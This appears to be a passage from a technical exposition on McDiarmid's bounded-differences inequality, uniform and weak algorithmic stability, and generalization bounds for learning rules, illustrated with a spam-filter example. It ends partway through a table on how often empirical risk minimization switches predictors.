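# Bounded-difference inequalities for learning-algorithm errors and the role of weak stability

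## Learning errors and the bounded-differences inequality

A bounded-differences inequality limits the probability that a function of many independent random inputs is far from its mean, if changing any one input never changes the function's value much. Colin McDiarmid published the standard version in 1989. It generalizes an inequality for sums that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 and Kazuoki Azuma extended to certain dependent sequences in 1967. Statisticians and computer scientists have applied it to random graphs, density estimates and the errors of machine-learning methods. In *Stability and Generalization* (2002), Bousquet and Elisseeff trace the learning applications to Devroye's *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation* (1991).

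In learning, the inputs are training examples, and the function measures how much worse a predictor does on new data than on its training data. Learning theorists call a method stable when no single example has much influence on its output. McDiarmid's inequality requires that replacing one example change the function only slightly, for every possible sample, and many ordinary methods fail this requirement on some samples. Weak stability requires small changes only on nearly all samples, and since 2002 researchers have been studying how much of the original guarantee still holds under this weaker condition.

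### The learning problem

A learner trains a filter to sort email into spam and legitimate mail, using n = 10,000 labelled messages. Each message is an example z = (x, y), where x is the text and y is the label, +1 or −1. The examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution and form the training sample S. A learning rule maps training samples to predictors, and h_S denotes the predictor it returns for S. Unless a result requires otherwise, the rule is deterministic and does not depend on the order of the examples. The loss ℓ(h, z) measures how badly predictor h does on example z and lies between 0 and a constant M. For the filter, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so M = 1.

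The three central quantities appear in Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, a paper that first came out in 2002. The true error of h, written err(h), is its mean loss on a fresh example. Its training error err_S(h) is its average loss over the n examples in S. The generalization gap is the difference between them for the predictor learned from S:

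gen(S) = err(h_S) − err_S(h_S).

The learner can compute the training error but not the true error, because the distribution is unknown. A bound on the gap between them lets the learner bound the true error. If the filter mislabels 2% of its training messages, and the gap is below 1.5 percentage points with probability 95%, then the learner can be 95% confident that the true error is below 3.5%. A small gap does not by itself make a good filter. For example, a rule that labels all mail legitimate, whatever the sample, has a gap due only to sampling noise. Kutin and Niyogi acknowledge this but argue that poor training error is easy to detect, whereas bounding the gap requires theory.

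### A predictor fixed in advance

Suppose first that the filter came from somewhere else and the 10,000 messages serve only to test it. Its losses on them are independent numbers between 0 and M, each with mean err(h). This is the case that Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of the 1963 paper, settled with a bound that depends only on the ranges of the summands:

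P(err(h) − err_S(h) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for t gives t = M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the filter with δ = 0.05, t is 0.0122, so with probability at least 95% the true error exceeds the measured error by less than 1.22 percentage points.

Now suppose the filter is trained on the same messages used to test it. The losses ℓ(h_S, z_1), …, ℓ(h_S, z_n) are no longer independent, since each depends on the whole sample through h_S. Their mean is also no longer the true error, because h_S was chosen using each z_i. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, give the extreme case. For any sample, there is a predictor that labels all n training messages correctly and every other message wrongly. If no single message has positive probability, the gap between this predictor's true error and its training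 error is 1.

Hoeffding's inequality would apply to the selected predictor if that predictor had been fixed before the sample was drawn. For each fixed h, the bound fails on a set of samples of probability at most δ. This set differs between predictors, so a rule that selects a predictor after seeing the sample may select one for which the bound fails on that sample.

For a finite list of N candidates, the solution is to add up the probabilities of the unlucky sets. For M = 1, Bousquet and colleagues obtain a bound of √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) that holds for all N candidates at once. With a million candidate filters, the bound rises from 0.0122 to only 0.029. But the sum is infinite for an infinite class, and it is larger than necessary when the candidates resemble one another, because their unlucky sets overlap and the sum counts the overlap many times. A better method would work directly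 with the quantity of interest, even though it is a complicated function of the sample and not an average.

### McDiarmid's inequality and its proof

Let X_1, …, X_n be independent random inputs and let f be a real-valued function of all of them. The bounded-differences condition requires constants c_1, …, c_n such that replacing input i changes f by at most c_i, whatever the values of the other inputs. Then, for every t > 0,

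P(f − Ef ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σc_i²),

where Ef is the mean of f and the sum runs over all n inputs. The same bound applied to −f covers deviations below the mean, and the two together double the right-hand side. If f is the average of n numbers between 0 and M, then c_i = M/n, the sum of squares is M²/n, and Hoeffding's inequality comes back exactly. Nothing requires f to be an average, though, or to have a usable formula.

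*McDiarmid's Inequality* (Hsu, 2024) gives a short proof of the inequality. Later work on weak stability changes particular steps of that proof, so its details matter here.

Let V_i be the mean of f given the first i inputs, with the later ones still random. Then V_0 is Ef, V_n is f, and the increments D_i = V_i − V_{i−1} add up to f − Ef. Given the first i − 1 inputs, D_i has mean zero, because V_{i−1} is the average of V_i over the possible values of the i-th input. This property makes the sequence V_0, …, V_n a martingale.

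The next job is to bound the range of each increment. Hold the first i − 1 inputs at their revealed values and compare two candidate values, a and b, for input i. Since the inputs are independent, the later ones have the same distribution in either case, so the two conditional means differ by the average of a single difference:

V_i(a) − V_i(b) = E[f(x_1, …, x_{i−1}, a, X_{i+1}, …, X_n) − f(x_1, …, x_{i−1}, b, X_{i+1}, …, X_n)].

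The quantity inside the brackets never exceeds c_i, so neither does its average. D_i therefore lies in an interval of length at most c_i. The interval's position may depend on the past, but the bound on its length is constant.

Hoeffding's lemma then bounds the exponential moment of a variable with limited range. If D has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c, then E exp(λD) ≤ exp(λ²c²/8) for every λ. The course notes *Details and Complements for Lecture 6* (2021) prove this using the function K(λ) = ln E exp(λD). Both K and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. The second derivative at λ is the variance of D after its distribution is reweighted in proportion to exp(λD). The reweighted variable stays in the same interval, so its variance is at most c²/4, the value reached when each endpoint has probability 1/2. Taylor's theorem then gives K(λ) ≤ (λ²/2)(c²/4) = λ²c²/8, which proves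 the lemma.

The increments depend on one another, but one can still multiply their exponential moments by working backwards from the last. Given the first n − 1 inputs, the factor exp(λD_n) has conditional mean at most exp(λ²c_n²/8). That is a constant, so it comes out of the expectation, and the same step applies to D_{n−1}, and so on down to D_1. The result is

E exp(λ(f − Ef)) ≤ exp(λ²Σc_i²/8).

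Finally, for λ > 0, f − Ef ≥ t exactly when exp(λ(f − Ef)) ≥ exp(λt). Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this event by exp(−λt + λ²Σc_i²/8). The exponent is smallest at λ = 4t/Σc_i², where it equals −2t²/Σc_i².

The result is stronger partly because it uses the length of the interval containing each increment D_i rather than the size of the increment. A cruder argument uses only that |D_i| ≤ c_i, which allows an interval of length 2c_i. According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012), the finer argument gains a factor of 4 in the exponent. For the fixed filter, the cruder argument would widen the margin from 0.0122 to 0.0245. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) states the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality in the form needed here, where the interval's endpoints may depend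 on the past but a constant bounds the distance between them. The increments are also uncorrelated and each has variance at most c_i²/4, so the variance of f is at most Σc_i²/4, as Devroye showed.

### What the proof asks of the inputs and of the function

The proof uses independence only when comparing a with b. Without it, learning the value of input i could change the distribution of all the later inputs, and the conditional mean could jump by far more than c_i. Suppose all 10,000 inputs are copies of a single fair coin flip, with values 0 and 1, and f is their average. Changing one argument moves f by 1/10,000, so the bounded-differences condition holds. But the first input determines all the others, so revealing it moves the conditional mean from 1/2 to 0 or 1. The formula would give each of these outcomes a probability of at most exp(−5000), when each actually has probability 1/2.

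The proof uses the worst case in the same step and again in the multiplication. The range of D_i must stay below c_i for every past and every pair of values a and b, because only a constant can come out of the expectation. The proof needs slightly less than the usual condition, since the difference has to be small only on average over the later inputs. But in practice people check the condition on all inputs, regardless of how probable they are. For example, a function might change by at most 1/n under any replacement, except on a set of samples of total probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, where each replacement can change it by 1. Then every c_i must be 1. With n = 10,000, their squares sum to 10,000, and the bound on the probability of a deviation of one half is 0.99995, which guarantees almost nothing.

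Even when the function behaves well everywhere, McDiarmid's bound also ignores the distribution of the inputs, which makes it loose in easy problems. For example, the losses of a fixed filter with a true error of 1% vary far less than Hoeffding's lemma allows for. Bernstein's inequality, which Bousquet and colleagues also present, uses the variance and gives a 95% margin of about 0.0026 instead of 0.0122. *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence* (2026) derives bounds that depend on the distributions of the inputs as well as on the constants c_i. For sums of yes-or-no variables, these bounds are strictly sharper than an earlier distribution-dependent bound over a range of deviations.

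### The largest gap over a class

There are two quite different functions of the sample to which a learning theorist can apply the inequality. One is the largest gap over a whole class H of predictors,

Φ(S) = the supremum over h in H of err(h) − err_S(h).

If the rule always returns a member of H, then gen(S) ≤ Φ(S), so an upper bound on Φ(S) also bounds gen(S) without any analysis of how the rule finds its predictor. This approach is called uniform convergence.

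The bounded-differences condition costs nothing here. Replace one example and keep h fixed: err(h) stays put, and one of the n terms in err_S(h) changes by at most M. Every member's gap therefore moves by at most M/n, and so does the largest of them. So c_i = M/n for any class, any distribution and any learning rule, and

P(Φ − EΦ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/M²).

This expression is the same as for a single predictor fixed in advance. In the running example, Φ exceeds its mean by 0.0122 or more with probability at most 5%, whether H contains two filters or infinitely many. In 1991, Devroye applied this observation to the largest discrepancy between observed and true frequencies over a family of sets.

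The remaining difficulty is to bound the mean EΦ, about which McDiarmid's inequality gives no information. Suppose H contains every possible filter. The condition still holds with c_i = 1/n, but the largest gap Φ is 1 on every sample, because H includes a filter that is right on S and wrong everywhere else. Φ then always equals its mean, but a mean of 1 gives no useful bound on the error.

The standard way to bound the mean of Φ is symmetrization, which uses a hypothetical second sample S′, independent of S and of the same size. Since err(h) is the mean of err_{S′}(h), the mean of Φ is at most the mean of the largest difference err_{S′}(h) − err_S(h) over h. Exchanging the i-th examples of S and S′ leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so multiplying the i-th difference in losses by an independent random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, does not change this bound. Splitting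 the resulting sum in two gives EΦ ≤ 2R, where R is the mean of the supremum over h of (1/n)Σσ_iℓ(h, z_i). R is called the Rademacher average of the class, and it measures how well the losses of the best h in the class can match random signs.

For two-valued predictors, Bousquet and colleagues bound 2R by 2√(d ln(en/d)/n), where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear filters on nine numerical features have d = 10. With n = 10,000, the bound on the mean is about 0.178, some fifteen times the 0.0122 that McDiarmid's inequality adds for the fluctuation. A more careful argument removes the logarithm but introduces an unspecified constant.

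Every step of this route now has a machine-checked proof. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) verified McDiarmid's inequality, the symmetrization argument and the final bound in the proof-checking language Lean. They work with losses between −b and b, so their constant is 2b/n, which matches M/n for a range of length M. They also had to address a condition that textbooks tend to leave implicit, since the supremum over an uncountable class need not be a random variable. They prove the theorem first for countable classes, then extend it to classes in which a countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every member and the losses vary continuously from one member to the next.

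### The gap of the learned predictor

The other candidate is gen(S) itself. Bousquet and Elisseeff compare the two and choose gen(S) because a learning rule may never search most of its class, and because the class may have no description from which to assess its size. The bound above is vacuous, for example, for the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a message by the labels of the most similar training messages. Each of its predictions depends on only a few examples, but the predictors it can produce form a class of infinite VC dimension.

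Here the constants c_i in the bounded-differences condition depend on the learning rule and are no longer automatically small. Replacing z_i directly changes one term of the training error by at most M/n. It also changes the predictor from h_S to some h_{S′}, which can change the loss on the other n − 1 training examples and the true error. If the two predictors are very different, either error can change by nearly M.

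If every c_i equals c, the 95% margin is c√(n ln 20/2), which is about 122c for n = 10,000. The margin is again 0.0122 when c = 1/n, but it rises to 0.122 when c = 0.001 and to 1.22 when c = 0.01, which is 1/√n. A margin of 1.22 is uninformative because the filter's gap can never exceed 1. The influence of one example must therefore shrink faster than 1/√n for the bound to be useful, and in proportion to 1/n for it to match the margin of a predictor fixed in advance.

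In a density estimate that spreads each data point into a small bump of fixed width, one point has an influence of order 1/n on the total error. Devroye had already warned that the bounded-differences condition may fail if the data also select the width, since one point might change the selection. Many learning rules make such selections. Bousquet and Elisseeff satisfied the condition by assuming uniform stability, a cap on how much removing any one example, from any sample, can change the loss at any test point. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most twice that cap.

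The mean of gen(S) needs its own argument too, and this time symmetrization over a class is not available. Bousquet and Elisseeff use an exchange of names instead. Let z′ be a fresh example and let S′ be the sample S with z′ in place of z_i. The mean true error is the mean of ℓ(h_S, z′). Because the examples are alike in distribution and their order does not matter, the mean training error is the mean of ℓ(h_S, z_i), and renaming z_i as z′ turns that into the mean of ℓ(h_{S′}, z′). Subtracting,

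E gen(S) = E[ℓ(h_S, z′) − ℓ(h_{S′}, z′)].

The mean gap equals the average drop in loss at a point when that point is added to the training sample. If this drop is at most β, so is the mean gap, which is why one stability assumption can bound both the mean gap and the deviations from it.

The assumption must concern losses at individual points, because bounded differences of gen(S) alone do not guarantee a small gap. A simplified case of a construction by Kutin and Niyogi shows this. Suppose the filter memorizes its training messages with their labels and calls all other mail legitimate. Suppose also that 30% of mail is spam, the text determines the label, and no message recurs. The training error is then 0 and the true error 0.30 on every sample, so no replacement changes the gap, and McDiarmid's inequality holds with every c_i = 0. The gap always equals its mean, but that mean is 0.30.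 It is not zero because, in the exchange formula, the loss on a fresh spam message drops from 1 to 0 when the message enters the sample.

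## Uniform stability and the first exponential bounds, 1978 to 2002

The earliest stability results concern the leave-one-out estimate, which replaces the training error as an estimate of the true error. For each i, the learner trains on the other n − 1 examples and tests the resulting predictor on z_i. The estimate is the average loss over these n tests. It suits rules such as nearest neighbours, whose training error can be uninformative. For example, the rule that copies the label of the single nearest message has a training error of 0 if no message appears twice, because each training message is its own nearest neighbour. Its generalization gap then equals its true error.

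### Leave-one-out estimates for local rules

A rule is k-local if its prediction at a point depends only on the k training examples closest to that point. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, showed that for every such rule trained on n examples, the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the true error is at most a constant divided by n, whatever the distribution. Removing an example can change the prediction at a fresh point only if the example is among that point's k nearest neighbours, which by symmetry has probability k/n. The n leave-one-out tests share almost all their training data but still behave much like independent tests of a single predictor.

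*Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) gives the constant as about 0.25 + 6k, so for k = 1 and n = 10,000 the mean squared difference is at most 0.000625. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation of t or more by the mean square divided by t², which gives a 95% margin of 0.11. This margin grows as 1/√δ, where δ is the failure probability. At δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 25, which is useless for a quantity that never exceeds 1. Hoeffding's margin for a fixed predictor grows only as √ln(1/δ), from 0.0122 at δ = 0.05 to 0.026 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

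Devroye and Wagner did obtain an exponential tail for k-local rules. The probability that the leave-one-out estimate is off by more than t is at most

2 exp(−nt²/18) + 6 exp(−nt³/(108k(γ_d + 2))),

where γ_d is the largest number of distinct points in d dimensions that can share one nearest neighbour. It is 2 on a line and 6 in the plane, and their general upper bound on it grows as 3^d. The proof adds m imaginary fresh examples to the sample and applies Hoeffding's inequality to them. These additions must not disturb many of the original predictions, so m can be only a small multiple of nt, and this turns the usual t² in the exponent into t³.

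For k = 1, two features and n = 10,000, this bound gives a 95% margin of 0.75, compared with 0.11 from Chebyshev's inequality. The exponential bound is tighter only with more data and smaller failure probabilities. With a million examples and a failure probability of one in a million, it gives a margin of 0.24, compared with Chebyshev's 2.5. The argument relies on the geometry of neighbours, so it does not apply to rules that use the whole sample.

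### What leave-one-out bounds could not give

A more general inequality appeared in a second paper from the same year. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, proved that for any classification rule that ignores the order of its examples, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate is at most

1/(2n) + 3P(removing one example changes the prediction at a fresh point).

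They applied it to rules that take a weighted vote over all the training examples, where each example's weight depends on its distance from the new point. If the nonzero weights stay within a fixed ratio of one another, the mean squared error is of order 1/√n.

They also gave an example that rules out a general exponential tail bound for the error of the leave-one-out estimate. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, unrelated to the text, and the filter gives every message the majority label of its training sample. Its true error is always 1/2. If the sample holds exactly 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, leaving out any message puts the other class in the majority, so the filter gets the omitted message wrong. The leave-one-out estimate is then 1, which is off by 1/2. A balanced sample of this size has probability about 0.008, and this probability falls only as 1/√n with sample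 size n. The training error on the same sample is exactly 1/2, so the generalization gap is 0 and the example does not rule out an exponential tail for the gap.

In *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* (1997; journal version 1999), Kearns and Ron wanted a stability condition that would cover empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses a predictor with the least training error from a fixed class. Requiring similar predictions before and after removing a training example seemed too strict for ERM, because two very different predictors may have nearly equal true errors, and one more example can change which one ERM chooses. They therefore required only error stability, which means that, with high probability, removing an example changes the true error of the learned predictor very little.

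For ERM over a class of VC dimension d, error stability follows from uniform convergence, because both predictors have true errors close to the best in the class. Kearns and Ron then showed that the leave-one-out estimate for ERM is never below the training error. If the predictor trained on all the data errs on z_i, the one trained without z_i must err on it too, or it would have had a lower error on the full sample. Since uniform convergence keeps the training error close to the true error, the estimate is rarely much too low. Its mean equals the mean true error after training on n − 1 examples, so it cannot often be much too high either. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimate is at most

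(8/δ)√((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n).

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 18. Kearns and Ron called such results sanity checks, meant to show that the leave-one-out estimate's dependence on d and n is not much worse than the training error's. They used the coin-flip example to show that the factor 1/δ is unavoidable in general.

They also showed that error stability is not enough, even when the class is simple. In their example, an even number of points lie on a circle and the correct label is always 0. Each available predictor labels one half of the circle 1 and the other half 0, so every predictor has a true error of 1/2 and error stability is perfect. But the rule can use the sum of the training points to choose its half-circle so that the n leave-one-out tests either all succeed or all fail, which makes the estimate always wrong by 1/2.

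### From leave-one-out to the gap

Bousquet and Elisseeff adapted the variance argument to the training error. They bounded the mean of gen(S)² by M²/(2n) + 3Mb, where b is the mean absolute change in the loss at a training example when a fresh example replaces it. The single-nearest-neighbour rule shows how stability at a training example differs from stability at a fresh one. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, give a short proof that removing an example changes that rule's loss at a fresh point by at most 1/n on average. But at the removed example the loss goes from 0 to what it would be on a fresh example, so b equals the rule's mean true error. With many neighbours, the training error becomes a usable estimate of the true error. For the majority vote of k neighbours, Devroye and Wagner bounded the mean squared difference between the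 two by twice the corresponding quantity for the leave-one-out estimate, plus a term of order 1/√k.

Even when b is as small as 1/n, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin proportional to 1/√δ. For M = 1 and n = 10,000, the 95% margin is 0.084. If someone compares 1,000 settings of a rule and wants all the bounds to hold together, each must fail with probability at most 0.00005, which raises the margin to 2.6. An exponential tail would keep the margin small enough for such comparisons, but McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on the change from every replacement, and a limit on the average change is not enough.

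### The theorem of Bousquet and Elisseeff

A learning rule has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(h_S, z) − ℓ(h_{S′}, z)| ≤ β

for every sample S, every S′ that differs from S by one replacement, and every test point z. The definition involves no probability. Bousquet and Elisseeff, in *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, an earlier conference paper, used this version. The removal version in their 2002 article doubles β wherever it appears in the bound below.

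Replacing one training example changes the loss at every point by at most β, so it also changes the mean loss on a fresh example, err(h_S), by at most β.

When one training example is replaced, the loss at each of the other n − 1 examples changes by at most β. Together, these changes move the training error by at most (n − 1)β/n, which is less than β. The replaced example's term moves it by at most M/n, because losses lie between 0 and M. The conference paper used 2M/n for this term, and the 2002 article removed the factor of 2.

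The gap therefore satisfies the bounded-differences condition with c_i = 2β + M/n for every i. The squares of these constants sum to (2nβ + M)²/n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives

P(gen(S) − E gen(S) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/(2nβ + M)²).

The mean E gen(S) is at most β, by the exchange of examples in the previous section. Setting the right-hand side above equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

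err(h_S) ≤ err_S(h_S) + β + (2nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound contains no VC dimension or other measure of the class of predictors. For β = 1/n, M = 1 and n = 10,000, it limits the gap to 0.037 with 95% confidence. If each of the 1,000 settings above is uniformly stable at that level, the limit for all of them at once rises only to 0.067. Elisseeff and colleagues give such multiple comparisons as the reason to want uniform stability, even though it is a stricter requirement.

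### Why regularization gives uniform stability

A regularized rule minimizes the training error plus a penalty on large predictors. Take predictors f(x) = w·x, where w is a vector of weights and every feature vector x has length at most κ. The rule chooses the w that minimizes

F_S(w) = (1/n)Σℓ(w, z_i) + λ‖w‖²,

where λ > 0 is the regularization strength. Assume that the loss is a convex function of the prediction f(x) and changes by at most σ times any change in the prediction.

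The penalty makes F_S strongly convex: it rises at least quadratically as one moves away from its minimum. To see this, let w be the minimizer, let v be any other vector, and take a point a fraction s of the way from w to v. The average loss there is at most the same mixture of its values at w and v. The squared length is lower than the mixture of ‖w‖² and ‖v‖² by exactly s(1 − s)‖v − w‖². Since F_S is nowhere below F_S(w),

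F_S(w) ≤ (1 − s)F_S(w) + sF_S(v) − λs(1 − s)‖v − w‖².

Subtracting (1 − s)F_S(w), dividing by s and letting s go to 0 gives F_S(v) ≥ F_S(w) + λ‖v − w‖².

Now replace z_i with z_i′ to obtain S′, and let w′ minimize F_{S′}. Applying the inequality once to each objective and adding the results gives

2λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ F_S(w′) − F_S(w) + F_{S′}(w) − F_{S′}(w′).

The penalties cancel on the right, and so do the losses at the n − 1 common examples. What remains is 1/n times the sum of two changes in loss between w and w′, one at z_i and one at z_i′. The two weight vectors differ in their predictions at any point by at most κ‖w − w′‖, so each change in loss is at most σκ‖w − w′‖. Hence

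2λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ 2σκ‖w − w′‖/n,

and ‖w − w′‖ ≤ σκ/(λn). Multiplying by σκ once more turns this into a bound on the change in loss at any test point:

β ≤ σ²κ²/(λn).

The bound does not depend on the number of features. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the result for kernel methods, in which w may have infinitely many coordinates and κ² bounds the kernel k(x, x). They obtain the same 1/(λn) rate for rules that take a weighted average of many predictors and penalize the relative entropy between the chosen weights and fixed initial weights.

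Regularized least squares uses the loss (f(x) − y)². If this loss never exceeds M, changing a prediction by a given amount changes the loss by at most 2√M times that amount, so σ = 2√M and β ≤ 4Mκ²/(λn). The assumption on M matters because weak regularization permits large weights. For labels between −1 and 1, comparing the minimizer with w = 0 gives ‖w‖ ≤ 1/√λ, so M can be as large as (1 + κ/√λ)².

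A support vector machine trains with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), for which σ = 1. The spam filter, though, is judged by its labels, and the loss of a label is either 0 or 1, so a filter that ever changes a label cannot have a small β for that loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff instead measure error with a clipped loss, which is 1 for a wrong label, falls linearly to 0 as yf(x) rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 after that. Because this loss is between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than f(x), the theorem applies with M = 1 and β = κ²/(λn). The clipped loss is also never below the label's loss, so the filter's true rate of wrong labels is bounded by its clipped training error plus the stability terms. Their support vector machine has no constant offset in f, and they left open whether the result extends to the usual version, which has one.

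### The cost of β√n

Multiplying out the deviation term in the theorem gives

M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + β√(2n ln(1/δ)).

The left-hand term is Hoeffding's margin for a predictor fixed in advance. The right-hand term grows as β√n, and equals 245β at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, although the mean gap is at most β. The table gives the whole deviation for M = 1, with the corresponding λ for a support vector machine with κ = 1. The two-sided values use ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ).

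| λ | β | Deviation above the mean | Two-sided deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed predictor | 0 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.0001 = 1/n | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 = 1/√n | 2.46 | 2.73 |

For β = 1/n, relying on stability loosens the bound by a factor of 3 compared with a fixed predictor. For β = 1/√n, the bound is vacuous, even though the mean gap is at most 0.01. The deviation exceeds 1 when λ is below about 0.025. For regularized rules in general, the bound is of order 1/(λ√n), so, as Bousquet and Elisseeff point out, λ must stay well above 1/√n for the bound to be informative.

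The learner cannot simply choose a large λ, because the penalty also limits how well the predictor can fit. In a support vector machine with κ = 1, setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the learned weight vector has length at most 1/(2λ). At λ = 1, every output f(x) therefore lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The clipped loss on each message is then at least 1/2, so the clipped training error is also at least 1/2, and a gap of 0.037 is of little use when the training error is that high.

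*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) describes a standard setting in which the best λ falls in the vacuous range. The losses are convex and lie between 0 and 1, σκ = 1, and w ranges over vectors of length at most 1. The stability proof still holds because the segment between two such vectors stays within the allowed set. With the penalty, the learned predictor's training error exceeds that of any fixed competitor in this set by at most λ. The gap adds at most β = 1/(λn) on average. The sum λ + 1/(λn) is smallest at λ = 1/√n, where both terms equal 1/√n. For n = 10,000, each term is 0.01 and the total is 0.02, but the 95% bound is vacuous at this λ. Choosing λ to minimize the 95% bound instead gives λ ≈ 0.16 and a total of about 0.33.

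The factor √n comes from the sum of squares in McDiarmid's inequality. The inequality must hold for functions in which all n inputs contribute independent changes of size 2β, which have a standard deviation of order β√n. The proof does not show that the gap of a uniformly stable rule can fluctuate this much, and Bousquet and Elisseeff suspected in their conference paper that the martingale method overestimates the variance. When β is of order 1/n, the theorem is optimal up to constants, because even a fixed predictor's gap fluctuates by about 1/√n. For larger β, Feldman and Vondrak later removed most of the √n factor without further assumptions about the rule.

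## Learning rules that break the bounded-differences condition

Regularized rules have a small β because their penalty makes the objective strongly convex. Many other ordinary rules have no useful β, because uniform stability requires one bound to hold for every sample, every replacement and every test point. On a few rare samples, one replacement may change the predictor drastically. Two nearly identical predictors may still disagree at a badly chosen test point. If the loss is unbounded, one extreme example can change the result by any amount. These failures need different repairs, and some rules have more than one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large nonconvex models.

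### Rules that output labels

If the spam filter outputs only labels, replacing one training example changes its loss at a test point by 0 or 1. If the bound β on this change is below 1, no replacement can change any loss, so none can change a label. Since n replacements can turn any sample into any other, the rule must return the same filter for every sample, as Kutin and Niyogi point out.

This argument does not apply to real-valued predictions because small changes can add up. With β = 1/n, n replacements can change a loss by 1. In *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005) describe a uniformly stable rule as close to constant on similar samples, though it may return very different predictors on samples with little in common.

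This is why Bousquet and Elisseeff used the clipped loss, which depends on the real-valued score behind the label. This loss can be set to reach 0 at any score r on the correct side, not only at 1. It then changes at most 1/r times as fast as the score, so a score with stability β gives a loss with stability β/r, which replaces β in the bound.

For the support vector machine with λ = 1 and κ = 1, reducing r can lower the clipped training error but raises the limit on the gap. With r = 1, the machine's small scores keep the clipped training error at 1/2 or more, as shown earlier. With r = 1/4, a message adds nothing to this error once its score reaches 1/4 on the correct side, but the 95% limit on the gap rises from 0.037 to 0.11. As r shrinks towards 0, the clipped loss approaches the loss of the label itself, and β/r grows without bound.

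This remedy requires a stable score, which a real-valued output does not guarantee. The Lasso is least-squares regression with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that the Lasso's uniform stability is no better than the trivial bound for the same problem with half as many features. A small example suggests why. If two features are equal on all training messages but one, the other messages determine only the sum of the two weights, and the penalty is the same for any split of a positive sum into nonnegative weights. If the remaining message contains only the second feature, it can move all the weight to that feature. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights avoids this tie because, for a given sum, it is smallest when the two weights are equal.

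A classifier's labels can be unstable even when its scores are stable. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) note in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* that when two labels have nearly equal scores, an arbitrarily small change can reverse their order. Their classifier returns a set of candidate labels in such cases. Bousquet and Elisseeff's result still bounds the rate of wrong labels, but it does not limit how often replacing one training example changes a particular predicted label.

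### Rare switches in empirical risk minimization

ERM over a finite class of label-valued predictors has no score to which stability could apply. Kutin and Niyogi divide the set of all samples into regions, one for each predictor that ERM might choose. If a sample from one region is changed into a sample from another, one example at a time, the chosen predictor must change at some step. At that step, the loss at some test point changes by the full difference between the two predictors' losses, however large n is. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a uniformly stable rule must depart significantly from ERM and accept extra training errors.

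The training error of ERM still satisfies the bounded-differences condition. Replacing one training example changes each predictor's training error by at most M/n, so the lowest training error, which ERM attains, also changes by at most M/n. As Rakhlin and colleagues observe, only ERM's true error can then break the condition.

A class of two filters is enough to show how often this happens. One filter calls every message legitimate and the other calls every message spam, so ERM picks the majority label of the sample. Let p ≥ 1/2 be the share of legitimate mail. The two true errors are 1 − p and p, which differ by Δ = 2p − 1. Let K be the number of legitimate messages in the sample, and suppose that n is even and that ERM resolves a tie in favour of the all-legitimate filter. One replacement changes K by at most 1, so it can switch the filter only if K is n/2 or n/2 − 1. The probability of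 an exact tie is

P(K = n/2) = C(n, n/2)(p(1 − p))^(n/2) ≈ √(2/(πn)) (1 − Δ²)^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose n/2 messages out of n. The probability of n/2 − 1 is smaller by a factor of about (1 − p)/p, so the two together come to about P(K = n/2)/p.

Even on these samples, most replacements leave the filter unchanged. At an exact tie, a random replacement switches the filter only if it removes a legitimate message, which has probability 1/2, and puts in spam, which has probability 1 − p. A switch in the opposite direction is equally likely overall, since it is the same exchange with the old and new messages trading places. The exceptional probability η, taken over both the sample and the replacement, is therefore

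η = (1 − p)P(K = n/2).

For p = 1/2, this is about 1/√(2πn), the value given in *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Rubinstein and Simma, 2010). For p > 1/2, the factor (1 − Δ²)^(n/2) is at most exp(−nΔ²/2), so η is exponentially small in n. The table gives the results for n = 10,000.

| Legitimate mail | Difference in true error, Δ | Some replacement would switch the filter | A random replacement switches it, η |
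|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.016 | 0.0040 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.0021 | 0.00053 |
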